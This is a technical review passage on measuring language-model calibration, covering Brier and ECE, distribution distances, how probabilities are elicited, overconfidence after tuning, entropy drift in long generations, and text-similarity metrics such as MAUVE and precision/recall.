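Brier = Σ (n_b/N)(f_b − o_b)² − Σ (n_b/N)(o_b − o)² + o(1 − o)

Here f_b is the forecast in group b, o_b is how often the event happened in that group, and o is how often it happened overall. The first sum is reliability, a squared calibration error, so lower is better despite the name. The second is resolution, which measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on the questions, which is one reason not to compare Brier scores across different question sets.

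Suppose a model assigns 0.9 confidence to half its answers, of which 80 percent are right, and 0.6 to the other half, of which 40 percent are right. Its reliability is 0.025, its resolution is 0.04 and the uncertainty is 0.24, for a Brier score of 0.225. A model that gives the same answers but always assigns 0.6 has a reliability and resolution of 0, for a Brier score of 0.24. The constant model has the better ECE (0 against 0.15), but the overconfident model has the better Brier score because its confidence helps a user tell right answers from wrong ones.

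A model can also have a good Brier score despite poor calibration. *Beyond the Final Layer* reports that LLaMA-3 had its worst ECE in Chinese, 41.9 percent, but nearly its best Brier score among the non-English languages. Its accuracy in Chinese was very low, which can produce this combination. For example, a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.42 and is always wrong has an ECE of 0.42 but a Brier score of 0.18. That is better than the 0.25 of a calibrated model that is right half the time and always gives a confidence of 0.5.

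The opposite problem, a low ECE with uninformative confidence, is common enough in tuned models to matter. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, observed that many of these models put nearly all their probability on a single option for almost every question. If a model always reports 0.95 and is right 94 percent of the time, its ECE is 0.01, but its confidence does not help identify the wrong 6 percent. Müller, Popovič and colleagues therefore show calibration plots with bin counts alongside the ECE. Another check is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The model that always reports 0.95 has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that AUROC measures only ranking, so it cannot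 replace a calibration score.

Language models rarely give the same token probability twice. If every forecast is different, each group of identical forecasts contains one case and the reliability term equals the whole Brier score, so researchers have to bin the forecasts. Sampled frequencies avoid this problem because 50 generations can produce only 51 different values.

### Distances between distributions

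Calibration scores require a single outcome for each case, but a survey question has a spread of answers. If 60 percent of people agree with a statement and a researcher treats "agree" as the correct answer, a model that gives it 0.6 will look underconfident by 0.4. Collecting more data does not remove this error. *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (2026) reports an experiment in which each case's label was itself a probability, and a perfect model had an ECE of about 0.115 at every sample size from 500 to 10,000.

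Researchers instead measure the distance between the reference distribution P and the model's distribution Q. Four measures are common:

- Total variation distance: ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i)
- Jensen–Shannon divergence: ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where M is the average of P and Q
- Wasserstein distance, for ordered options one step apart: Σ |F_i − G_i|, where F_i and G_i are the shares of P and Q at or below option i

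Total variation is the share of the model's answers that would have to change to match the reference. KL divergence is the extra log loss from using Q when the true distribution is P. Jensen–Shannon divergence stays the same when the two distributions are swapped and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. Wasserstein distance also counts how far each answer would have to move, so confusing "agree" with "disagree" counts twice as much as confusing it with "neutral".

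| | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Total variation | KL | Jensen–Shannon | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | | | | |
| Model A | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.146 | 0.023 | 0.18 |
| Model B | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.033 | 0.008 | 0.12 |

Model A is closer by total variation, and model B is closer by the other three measures. Model A predicts almost no disagreement, which KL divergence penalises heavily, and shifts those answers to the opposite end of the scale, which Wasserstein distance penalises. Total variation is a reasonable choice if every misplaced answer matters equally, but a poor one for checking whether a model preserves minority views.

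Sampling distorts these measures too. If a researcher draws 20 answers from a model that matches the reference exactly, there is a 12 percent chance that none of them is "disagree", which makes the estimated KL divergence infinite. Total variation stays finite, but even with 50 draws the same model has an expected estimated distance of about 0.07, more than twice the difference between models A and B.

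### Getting a forecast out of a language model

All these formulas need probabilities as inputs. To get these from a language model, a researcher first has to decide which strings count as which answer.

In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) describe a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The correct option is "whirlpool bath", but a model can put much of its probability on "bathtub", which is not one of the options. They call this surface form competition because different wordings of one answer compete for a fixed total probability. Asked which North American country has the most people, GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada", but "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

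Their remedy is to divide an option's probability after the question by its probability after a generic prompt such as "the answer is:", which cancels the advantage of common wordings. The method raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy on the CommonsenseQA dataset from 61.0 to 66.7 percent, but lowered it on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 73.5 to 63.3 percent. The ratios can exceed 1, so they can help choose an answer but cannot serve as calibrated probabilities.

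*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) shows that the total probability on the listed options limits how much harm competition from synonyms can do. If "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left for other strings. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that answer would total 0.45 and the model would still choose "whirlpool bath". But a calibration test could still be off by up to 0.10, because the true probability of the bath answer, including its synonyms, could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.65. Listing the options in the prompt usually shrinks the remainder. When the prompt also included two worked examples, competition could have changed at most 5 percent of tuned models' answers on any of three datasets. However, listing the options lowered accuracy in some base models.

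Putting letters on the options introduces another bias. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) gave llama-30B 1,000 questions with the correct answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D. It chose A 34.6 percent of the time and D 15.8 percent. On the full benchmark, its accuracy was 68.2 percent when every correct answer was A and 41.2 percent when every one was D. Shuffling the letters did little to reduce this kind of bias, but removing them reduced it sharply in most cases. The main cause is therefore a preference for certain letters rather than positions.

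A standard correction is to present the options in several orders and average the probability that each option's content receives. With four options, four rotations are enough to pair every option with every letter once. The average can also mislead, because a model that always answers A, regardless of content, averages 25 percent on every option, just like a model that is evenly split among them.

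Researchers often rescale the probabilities of the listed options to add up to 1. If a model gives "yes" 0.03, "no" 0.01 and everything else 0.96, rescaling makes it look 75 percent confident in "yes", even though it would usually write something else. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) adds up variants such as "Yes" and "yes" before rescaling and records the original total, which makes such cases visible.

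Sampling whole answers avoids the problem of unlisted wordings, but treating the most common answer's share of the samples as the model's confidence overstates it. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the more common one will on average make up 62 percent of ten samples and 56 percent of 50. A perfectly calibrated model will then look overconfident by 12 or 6 percentage points.

Scoring free-form answers also requires a grader to decide which are correct, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* identifies open-ended questions with many valid answers as the case where standard metrics fail. Even random grading errors have a systematic effect. If a grader marks 5 percent of correct answers wrong and 5 percent of wrong answers correct, a calibrated model's measured accuracy is 86 percent where its confidence is 90 percent, and 14 percent where its confidence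 is 10 percent. On a reliability diagram, this looks the same as a model whose probabilities are too extreme.

Commercial interfaces also distort scores. The version of GPT-3.5 that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2023 returned text without any probabilities. Jev, a commercial model that Li and colleagues tested, returns probabilities but rounds them to two decimals, and the values vary slightly between identical requests. Rounding 0.004 down to 0 makes the log loss infinite if the event happens. Some interfaces also apply top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, a distribution of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 becomes 0.67, 0.33 and 0, so sampling can never produce the third answer.

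### What a sound report states

A report of a calibration result should say how the researcher obtained the probabilities, because different methods can give very different probabilities for the same model. When Li and colleagues asked the open model Qwen3.8-27B about a statement and its negation, the sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.29 on average when they were read from the first token, and by 0.12 when the model stated them. The report should also give the prompt, the temperature and any truncation, the number of generations per question, and the rule for grouping and grading answers. Checking a sample of the grades by hand shows how much of the apparent miscalibration could come from grading errors.

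To interpret an ECE, readers need the number and type of bins, the number of questions, and the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would get. Researchers can estimate that baseline by keeping the model's confidences and drawing each outcome at random, with probability equal to the confidence for that case. They then compute the ECE and repeat the simulation many times. An observed ECE of 0.04 is no evidence of miscalibration if perfectly calibrated models usually score between 0.03 and 0.05 on the same test.

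Intervals are usually computed with the bootstrap, which recomputes the score on many new datasets drawn at random, with replacement, from the original cases. Müller and colleagues use 1,000 such datasets for their 95 percent intervals. The bootstrap should draw whole questions rather than individual answers, because answers to the same question are not independent tests. The interval shows how much the score varies but does not remove its upward bias, so the perfect-model baseline is still needed. For a comparison with human answers, the corresponding baseline is the distance between two random groups of respondents, because they will not match each other exactly either.

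## Token and answer calibration in base and tuned models

On multiple-choice questions, base models are usually close to calibrated and tuned models are usually overconfident. Researchers have reported this pattern since 2022, and two studies from 2026 find it again in newer open models. It is less clear how much of this overconfidence a simple correction can remove.

### The early results

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They labeled the answer options in each prompt with letters and compared the probability the model gave each letter with how often that option was correct. The largest model was well calibrated on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and even on TruthfulQA, where there are theoretical reasons to expect poor calibration. Calibration generally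 improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt.

Accuracy and calibration depended heavily on the question format. Both dropped sharply when Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", because the models chose that option too rarely. A model can apparently rank the listed answers without being able to detect whether any of them is right.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" also measures P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when the prompt shows a proposed answer and asks whether it is true or false. For answers taken from the datasets, the largest model's P(True) was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. For answers the model had generated itself, P(True) was poorly calibrated and often near 50 percent when the prompt had no worked examples, but it became reasonably calibrated with twenty.

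In a further experiment, they trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer correctly. The 52-billion-parameter model, trained only on trivia, distinguished trivia questions it could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.86. On a task that asks for the missing last word of a passage, its AUROC was 0.61, where guessing would give 0.5. To check whether such predictions reflect anything beyond a question's difficulty, they compared two models with different pretraining data. On average, each model predicted a 0.46 to 0.48 probability of answering correctly on questions that only it got right, and 0.41 on questions that only the other got right. The predictions therefore contain a little information about the particular model.

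OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is often cited for the contrast between base and tuned models. OpenAI compared GPT-4's answer probabilities before and after post-training and found that post-training made calibration worse. The comparison covers one model, and outsiders can't repeat it without the base version.

Overconfidence also varies a lot between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that GPT-4 was right on 93 percent of the medical licensing questions where it gave its answers an average probability of 0.96. GPT-3.5 was right only 55 percent of the time when it gave its answers a similar probability. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of tuning.

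### Tuning or the chat format?

People normally use tuned models through a chat template, a fixed layout that marks which words come from the user and which from the assistant. The template could itself cause overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested this on MMLU with six open models, running each as a base model, as a tuned model without the template, and as a tuned model with it. They read the probabilities of the four answer letters and computed ECE with ten equal-width bins.

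| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, no template | ECE, tuned, template | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 62.8% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 67.7% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81.4% | 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49.5% | 58.1% |
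| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73.0% | 74.5% |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 | 68.1% | 72.9% |

Tuning roughly triples the average calibration error, and the prompt template adds a little more. This is good evidence that most of the increase comes from changes to the model's weights rather than from the prompt's layout. The tuned models are also more accurate, which justifies some of their extra confidence, but not nearly all of it.

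Gemma 3 4B shows how far the problem can go. With the template it is wrong on 42 percent of questions, and its ECE is also 0.42. A model that was almost certain of every answer would get exactly this result. (The paper describes scoring all four options, but the figures seem to cover only the chosen one. At 58 percent accuracy, a Brier score averaged over four options couldn't exceed about 0.32, and the reported score is 0.416.)

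Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then placed the same answer in either the assistant's message or the user's, and asked the tuned model how likely the answer was to be correct. Average confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's message, by 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for a stated percentage and 27 for a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". ECE was also higher, by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 respectively. The same pattern appeared on mathematics problems and open-ended questions, and in the commercial model GPT-5.2, where ECE differed by 0.08 to 0.11.

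The researchers call this ownership bias and suggest presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence figure, which is easy and seems worth doing. But on the multiple-choice questions they inserted every option in turn, so the model's "own" answer was often one it would not have chosen. The effect there comes from where the answer appears in the conversation rather than from the model having produced it. The percentage prompts also differed slightly in wording ("your answer" versus "the answer"), which may account for part of the gap.

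### Token probabilities against repeated answers

Müller and colleagues extended the GPT-4 comparison to base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models, using four multiple-choice datasets ranging from factual recall to graduate-level science. Instruction tuning made ECE worse in most model families. They call the underlying change polarization, the tendency noted earlier to put nearly all the probability on a single option. This is worse than ordinary overconfidence because it leaves little difference in confidence between safer and riskier answers. If a model assigns 95 percent when it should assign 80, and 80 when it should assign 60, the user can still see which answers are safer.

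Their comparison is somewhat rough for the base models. Under the prompt they chose, the answer letters received 99 percent of the probability in instruction-tuned models but only 24 percent in base models, and the researchers rescaled the letters' probabilities to sum to 1. A different prompt would have raised the base models' share to 59 percent but lowered the tuned models' share. Some pairs also compare models from different releases, such as a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3.3 tuned one.

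In a second experiment, Müller and colleagues measured sampled frequencies in 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models. The models wrote out their reasoning, and their average response length ranged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic to 2,403 on the hardest science questions. The researchers used 250 questions per dataset, drew ten responses to each prompt, and took the level of agreement among them as the confidence. Agreement tracked correctness well across models and datasets, but P(True), read from the same responses, did not.

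A tuned model can assign a probability near 1 to whichever answer it has just reached and still reach different answers on different attempts. Repeated sampling measures that variation, but the token probability at the end of a chain of reasoning does not. This does not fully fit the results of Nakkiran and colleagues, who also measured sampled frequencies and found many tuned models overconfident. Their calibration theory covers direct answers, whereas Müller and colleagues always let the model reason first, which may restore the variation. The scoring also differs. On multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had the model judge each option separately, and three of every four judgements concerned a wrong option, which may often be easy to reject. Agreement between samples also fails as a measure of confidence when a model makes the same mistake every time.

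### How a reward sharpens the distribution

Training on rewards can produce this kind of overconfidence even when it works as intended. Suppose developers adjust a model to maximise its average reward minus a penalty, β × KL(tuned, base), for moving away from the base model. The best possible tuned model is then

p_tuned(y) = p_base(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward for response y, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, call the distribution on the right the target. Substituting it into the definition of KL divergence gives

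average reward − β × KL(tuned, base) = β ln Z − β × KL(tuned, target)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the tuned model, and the second is zero only when the tuned model equals the target.

Suppose a base model gives answer A a probability of 70 percent and answer B 30 percent. If A earns 1 more unit of reward than B and β is 0.5, the formula multiplies A's odds by e², or about 7.4, so the split becomes about 94.5 to 5.5. A smaller β makes the split more uneven. Real training doesn't reach this optimum, but it shifts the probabilities in the same direction.

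A fair grader doesn't prevent this. Suppose A is correct on 70 percent of a large set of questions that look alike to the model, and B is correct on the rest. If the grader gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, A earns 0.7 on average and B earns 0.3. With β at 0.5, the best model gives A a probability of about 84 percent. The tuned model is then overconfident by 14 points, even though the base model was calibrated on these questions and the grader made no mistakes. Real graders may make the problem worse. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work that found reward models favouring confident responses whether or not they were correct.

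### What temperature can restore

If tuning mostly pushes the model's probabilities towards 0 and 1, a higher temperature should pull them back. Kadavath and colleagues tried this on an Anthropic model tuned with human feedback. Its calibration looked very poor, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed it on three evaluations. On this view, tuning preserves much of the information in the probabilities and distorts only their scale.

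The reward formula suggests when this should work. For two-answer questions with β = 0.5, the table below compares the fair grader with one that always gives a fixed bonus of 1 to the answer with the higher probability under the base model (or to either one, if they are tied). Each figure is the probability of that answer.

| Base model | Fair grader | Fair grader, then temperature 2 | Fixed bonus | Fixed bonus, then temperature 2 |
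|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 88% | 73% |
| 70% | 84% | 70% | 94.5% | 81% |
| 90% | 98% | 87% | 98.5% | 89% |

With the fair grader, temperature 2 almost recovers the base model's probabilities, because the extra reward for the better answer grows with the base model's confidence in it. The fixed bonus is the same whatever that confidence is, so no single temperature can undo it. For example, a temperature that corrects the 90 percent case still leaves a case that should be at 50 percent at 73 percent.

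Adjusting the temperature also can't change which answer ranks first on a question, so it can't correct a model whose reward favoured the wrong answer. In a polarized model, it can bring ECE close to zero just by lowering the typical confidence to the model's average accuracy, which doesn't make the confidence more informative. Müller and colleagues argue that temperature can't repair polarized models because the remaining differences between their scores are mostly noise. They give this as a reason for not testing other temperatures, so they didn't test the claim. It may also not apply to the model Kadavath and colleagues rescaled, though they warned that more intensive reward training might cause distortions that temperature can't fix.

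The correction is also easiest to apply to a single answer letter. Using a temperature of 2.5 for every token of a long response would shift a lot of probability to unlikely tokens and tend to produce incoherent text. Another approach is to get the missing information from the base model. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) proposes using the base model to correct the tuned model's confidence without changing any weights, which requires access to both models.

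### Whether stated probabilities do better

Researchers often ask tuned models to state a probability instead of using their token probabilities. Results from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the stated probabilities are less well calibrated, contrary to a 2023 study they cite. With the chat template, stated percentages had an average ECE of 0.61, compared with 0.29 for P(True). The base models had lower errors on both measures, at 0.39 and 0.10 respectively.

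The very high ECE of 0.61 comes from a test that is unusually hard on a model that tends to agree. The researchers asked about each of the four options separately, so three-quarters of the proposed answers were wrong, and a model that replied "95 percent" every time would have an ECE of 0.70. The result shows that these models readily endorse incompatible answers, but it is weaker evidence of how well they would rate only the answer they had chosen.

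Müller and colleagues avoid part of this problem by asking models about answers they had reached themselves, but the results are no more encouraging. The instruction-tuned models gave only a few different confidence figures, mostly high and unrelated to accuracy. Reasoning models did slightly better, especially OpenAI's gpt-oss models on the hardest questions. On current evidence, asking a model for a number is not a reliable alternative to damaged token probabilities, at least in open models.

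### Exceptions and missing base models

Tuning doesn't always harm calibration. Müller and colleagues found little polarization in Mistral's instruction-tuned models. Results for reasoning models varied by developer. Token probabilities collapsed in gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral, both of which tended to settle on one option early in their reasoning. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 compared several options at greater length, and their calibration was similar to that of base models or better. Training methods are the most likely explanation, but the developers haven't disclosed enough to test it.

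*Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) reports another exception, in models that answer questions about images. Fine-tuning improved their calibration on more datasets than it harmed. The models in that comparison learned from example responses rather than rewards, so the result is compatible with the view that the kind of tuning affects calibration more than whether a model was tuned at all.

Base versions of the most capable models are rarely public, which limits all these comparisons. Müller and colleagues had no base version of gpt-oss to test, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues could measure ownership bias in GPT-5.2 but not how tuning had changed it. Almost all the before-and-after evidence therefore comes from OpenAI's own test of GPT-4 and from open models much smaller than the commercial systems most people use.

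## Comparing generated text with human text

A base model that is calibrated on single tokens and short answers can still write pages that differ statistically from human ones. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token of human-written text. When it generates text, its own output becomes the context for later tokens, so a slightly odd token can make the next prediction worse. Researchers look for the resulting drift in the model's probabilities, or compare large samples of model and human text.

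### How small errors build up

A model could match human text perfectly except that, at every step, it gives a probability of 0.001 to a token no person would write there. If the model samples that token, everything it writes afterwards is gibberish. On human text, this flaw adds only 0.001 nats per token to the log loss, because the bad token never occurs. In generated text, about 10 percent of samples have turned into gibberish by token 100, and 63 percent by token 1,000. Training on human text barely penalises the flaw and contains no examples of recovering from it.

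Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, found a large gap of this kind in leading models of the time. They measured it with perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the log loss, or roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. OpenAI's GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on text it had generated. Another transformer, trained on a different collection of text, had a much smaller gap, with perplexities of 28.1 on human text and 34.7 on its own.

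They also proved a limit on how large the gap can become. Let ε be the average KL divergence per word between human text and the model, T the length of the text and M the size of the vocabulary. After mixing in a little uniform noise to rule out probabilities near zero, they obtain

|log loss on human text − entropy of generated text| ≤ √(2ε(T + 1)) × (ln M + ln(1/ε)/T)

Both quantities on the left are averages per word. Entropy is the average negative log probability that a model gives to its own samples, and it is higher when the model spreads its probability more widely. The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much the average of a bounded quantity can differ between two distributions. That limit grows with the square root of their divergence, which is T × ε for a whole text.

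The guarantee is weak because, if ε is 0.01, the right-hand side exceeds ln M, the highest entropy any model can have, after about 50 words. Braverman and colleagues show that no better worst-case guarantee is possible. A low log loss alone is therefore weak evidence about the entropy of long generations.

### Entropy over the length of a text

A model is entropy calibrated if the entropy of its generations equals its log loss on human text, so that on average it is as uncertain when writing as it should be, given how well it predicts people. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, restate the earlier bound for a single position, without the factor for vocabulary size. At step t, entropy can differ from log loss by as much as ε + √(εt). With ε at 0.01, the bound is 0.11 nats at the first token, 1.01 at the hundredth and 3.17 at the thousandth.

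Entropy calibration, like ordinary calibration, is a weak requirement. A model that ignores context and predicts each token at its overall frequency meets it exactly. The test detects drift towards incoherence or repetition, but it can't show that the text is good.

Cao and colleagues tested base models from four families (Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia), with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. They used 5,000 examples from each of three datasets: Wikipedia articles, stories from a Reddit forum and solutions to programming contests. Each model received 128 tokens of human text, along with the story prompt or programming problem where there was one, and generated up to 1,024 more. At every position, the researchers compared the average entropy of the generations with the average log loss on the human continuations.

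Log loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly as the text went on, while the entropy of generated text rose. Among excerpts from one model, Qwen2.5-14B, those with high entropy were incoherent and sometimes broke down into fragments of words and code. Those with very low entropy repeated themselves or copied training documents. The best-written excerpts had entropy between these extremes.

Calibration error on prose fell slowly or not at all as models grew. Cao and colleagues fitted a power law to calibration error against model size. In the older families, Llama 2 and Pythia, the exponent was about 0 for both prose datasets and −0.2 for code. In the newer ones it was about −0.13 for prose and −0.35 for code. With an exponent of −0.10, cutting the error to a tenth requires model size to grow by a factor of 10 to the power 1/0.10, or ten billion. Training data must grow by the same factor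 if developers increase it in proportion to model size. With an exponent of −0.33, the factor is about a thousand.

Their explanation is that prose has more rare words and ideas than code. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common token is proportional to 1/i^α. With α = 1, the tenth most common token appears a tenth as often as the most common one, and with α = 1.5 about a thirty-second as often. In their simplified model, text goes wrong whenever the program generates a token that appeared only once in training. The chance of this at each step is proportional to m^(1/α − 1), where m is the number of training tokens. Kalai and Vempala used the same quantity, the share of training tokens that appear only once, in their bound on hallucination. Cao and colleagues measured an α of 1.114 for the stories and 1.5 for the code, so the predicted exponents are −0.10 and −0.33.

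The measured α for Wikipedia is 0.918, and the formula therefore predicts an exponent of +0.089, meaning that more data would make things worse. This prediction is not meaningful, because the derivation assumes an unlimited vocabulary, and frequencies with α of 1 or less then don't add up to a finite total. With only three datasets, the main support for the theory is that code improves faster than prose. The finding that entropy rises as the text goes on does not depend on the theory and is much better supported.

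### Stability at the cost of variety

People rarely see text this incoherent because most systems don't sample from an unmodified base model. Lowering the temperature or using top-p sampling suppresses unlikely tokens, including those that would make the text incoherent. But people sometimes write unlikely tokens too. Cao and colleagues lowered the temperature in steps from 1 to 0.8 and found that entropy fell while log loss on human text rose. Entropy and log loss became equal at a similar temperature for small and large models, which fits the finding that model size has little effect on this kind of calibration.

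Instruction tuning had a similar effect, reducing entropy and raising log loss. In the largest Qwen2.5 models the effect overshot, leaving entropy below log loss. Its size showed no consistent pattern across model families, and in Llama 3, tuning seemed to increase calibration error. The researchers suspect a fault in how their software handled that family's tokens, so that result is weak evidence either way.

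In theory, a model's text can be made stable without becoming less varied. Braverman and colleagues proved that raising the probability of each *whole text* to a power, then rescaling over all possible texts, can give an entropy-calibrated model whose log loss is no worse. Ordinary temperature scaling adjusts probabilities one token at a time, so it treats two equally likely tokens alike even if one usually leads to nonsense. Rescaling over whole texts accounts for the text likely to follow each token, but it requires a sum over every possible text.

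Cao and colleagues approximate this by adjusting each token according to the entropy of what would follow it:

new weight of a token = exp((1 + a) × ln p − a × H)

Here p is the token's original probability, H is the expected entropy of the rest of the text after that token, and a is a number fitted for each position. Suppose two tokens are equally likely, and the rest of the text would have 10 nats more entropy after the second. With a = 0.1, the split between them changes from 50–50 to 73–27. The procedure starts at the last position and works backwards, fitting a predictor of H at each stage. Cao and colleagues prove that the procedure calibrates the model without raising log loss if those predictors are accurate on new text.

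The procedure needs a separate predictor for every combination of position and candidate token. For 1,000 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is 50 million predictors, each of which needs training data from repeated sampling. So although the theorem shows that the trade-off isn't inevitable, developers can't yet use it to avoid the trade-off in a large model. Braverman and colleagues had earlier proposed a version that looks only one token ahead and needs less computation. Their calibration method lowered the perplexity of text from an LSTM, an older type of network, by about 20 points.

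### MAUVE

Entropy tests require token probabilities, and they ignore what the text is about. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, introduced a score that needs only two piles of text, P from people and Q from a model. It works as follows:

1. Collect several thousand texts of each kind. The experiments used 5,000 generations per setting.
2. Run every text through a language model, originally GPT-2 Large, and record the list of numbers with which that model represents it.
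3. Sort all the texts together into 500 clusters of similar ones, and count the share of P and the share of Q in each cluster.
4. Form a mixture R = λP + (1 − λ)Q of the two sets of shares. Plot exp(−5 × KL(Q, R)) against exp(−5 × KL(P, R)) for every λ between 0 and 1, and take the area under the curve.

KL(Q, R) is large when the model produces texts unlike any that people write, and KL(P, R) is large when it fails to produce texts that people do write. Because R is a mixture of P and Q, both divergences stay finite even if a cluster contains only human text or only generated text. A MAUVE score of 1 means the shares of human and generated text in each cluster match exactly.

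On web text from the largest GPT-2 model, always taking the most likely token gave a MAUVE score of 0.02, because it produced loops of repeated phrases. Plain sampling at temperature 1 scored 0.88, and top-p sampling scored 0.94. This is the entropy result in another form. Top-p sampling follows the model's distribution for each token less faithfully, but the finished texts are closer to human ones because fewer of them become incoherent. MAUVE scores fell as the generated texts got longer, whereas by an older measure, the Fréchet distance, the texts appeared to improve.

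Across eight combinations of model size and sampling method, MAUVE's ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with people's judgements of which text seemed more human. Changing the number of clusters or replacing GPT-2 with another model in the second step hardly affected the ranking. The absolute score does depend on such choices, so MAUVE scores from different papers aren't comparable.

Agreement with human judgements supports a measure less than it seems to, because people in these studies compare individual texts. Someone who reads one good story can't tell whether the model writes the same story every time. According to *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters* (2023), evaluators have long favoured measures that penalise bad text, because these agree better with human ratings of quality than measures of coverage do. MAUVE includes coverage, but it gives a single number, so a low score doesn't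 show whether coverage is the problem.

It also misses errors that leave the general character of a text unchanged. A set of biographies with every date wrong would probably fall into almost the same clusters as the originals. And a model that reproduced a representative selection of human documents word for word would get a near-perfect score.

### Precision and recall

*Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues, 2024) measures separately the two defects that MAUVE combines. Precision is the share of the model's texts that fall within the range of human text. Recall is the share of human texts that fall within the range of the model's.

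They illustrate the difference with news articles. The reference set contains world news and sport. One imitation contains only world news, and another is spread evenly over world news, sport, business and science. MAUVE gives the two imitations nearly identical scores. In the ideal case the scores would be equal, because the reference covers twice as many topics as the first imitation and half as many as the second, and MAUVE doesn't change when the reference and the imitation swap places. In the same case, the first imitation has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, and the second has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1.

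In practice, researchers have to estimate the range of each set. Le Bronnec and colleagues again use GPT-2 Large to represent 4,000 texts of each kind as points, then draw a ball around each point, just large enough to reach its fourth-nearest neighbour in the same set. A model's text counts towards precision if it lies inside the ball around any human text, and a human text counts towards recall if it lies inside the ball around any of the model's texts.

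In one experiment, models continued ten-word extracts from web pages. The tuned models (chat versions of Llama 2, Mistral 7B and others) had higher precision and lower recall than their base versions, as one would expect if tuning removes both the bad text and some of the variety. Larger models had higher recall. When models wrote Wikipedia-style biographies, adding examples to the prompt recovered much of the tuned models' variety, though the gain levelled off after a few examples. Tuned models can therefore still produce some of the variety missing from their default output.

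These measures ignore frequency, which is an important part of calibration. A model that wrote about world news 99 percent of the time and sport 1 percent could have almost perfect recall, since a few dozen sports articles may be enough to cover the range of sports writing. The balls are also sensitive to outliers. A strange document in the human set has a very large ball, and bad text may land inside it.

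A program can check whether computer code works, so *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) defines precision for code as the chance that a single attempt is correct. It defines recall as the chance that at least one of 100 attempts is correct, minus the chance that a single attempt is correct. These measures take little compute and don't depend on GPT-2, but recall defined this way is an odd measure of variety. A model that solved every problem in a hundred different ways would have a recall of 0, because its first attempt would always succeed.

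### Word statistics and a Brier score from samples

Researchers can also compare simple statistics of the generated and human text, such as average length, the number of distinct words divided by the total, or the rate at which word frequency falls with rank (the α above, often called the Zipf coefficient). These checks are quick, and a mismatch is easy to interpret. They reveal when generated texts stop too early, use too small a vocabulary or overuse a few words.

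A match on these three statistics is much weaker evidence than a mismatch, because shuffling all the words in a library while keeping each book the same length would change none of them. In the experiments of Pillutla and colleagues, text generated by always choosing the most likely token and text generated by plain sampling each differed from human text by 0.02 on the Zipf coefficient, although their MAUVE scores were very different. Counts of repeated phrases can mislead in the other direction, since a model that picks words at random repeats few phrases and so appears extremely varied.

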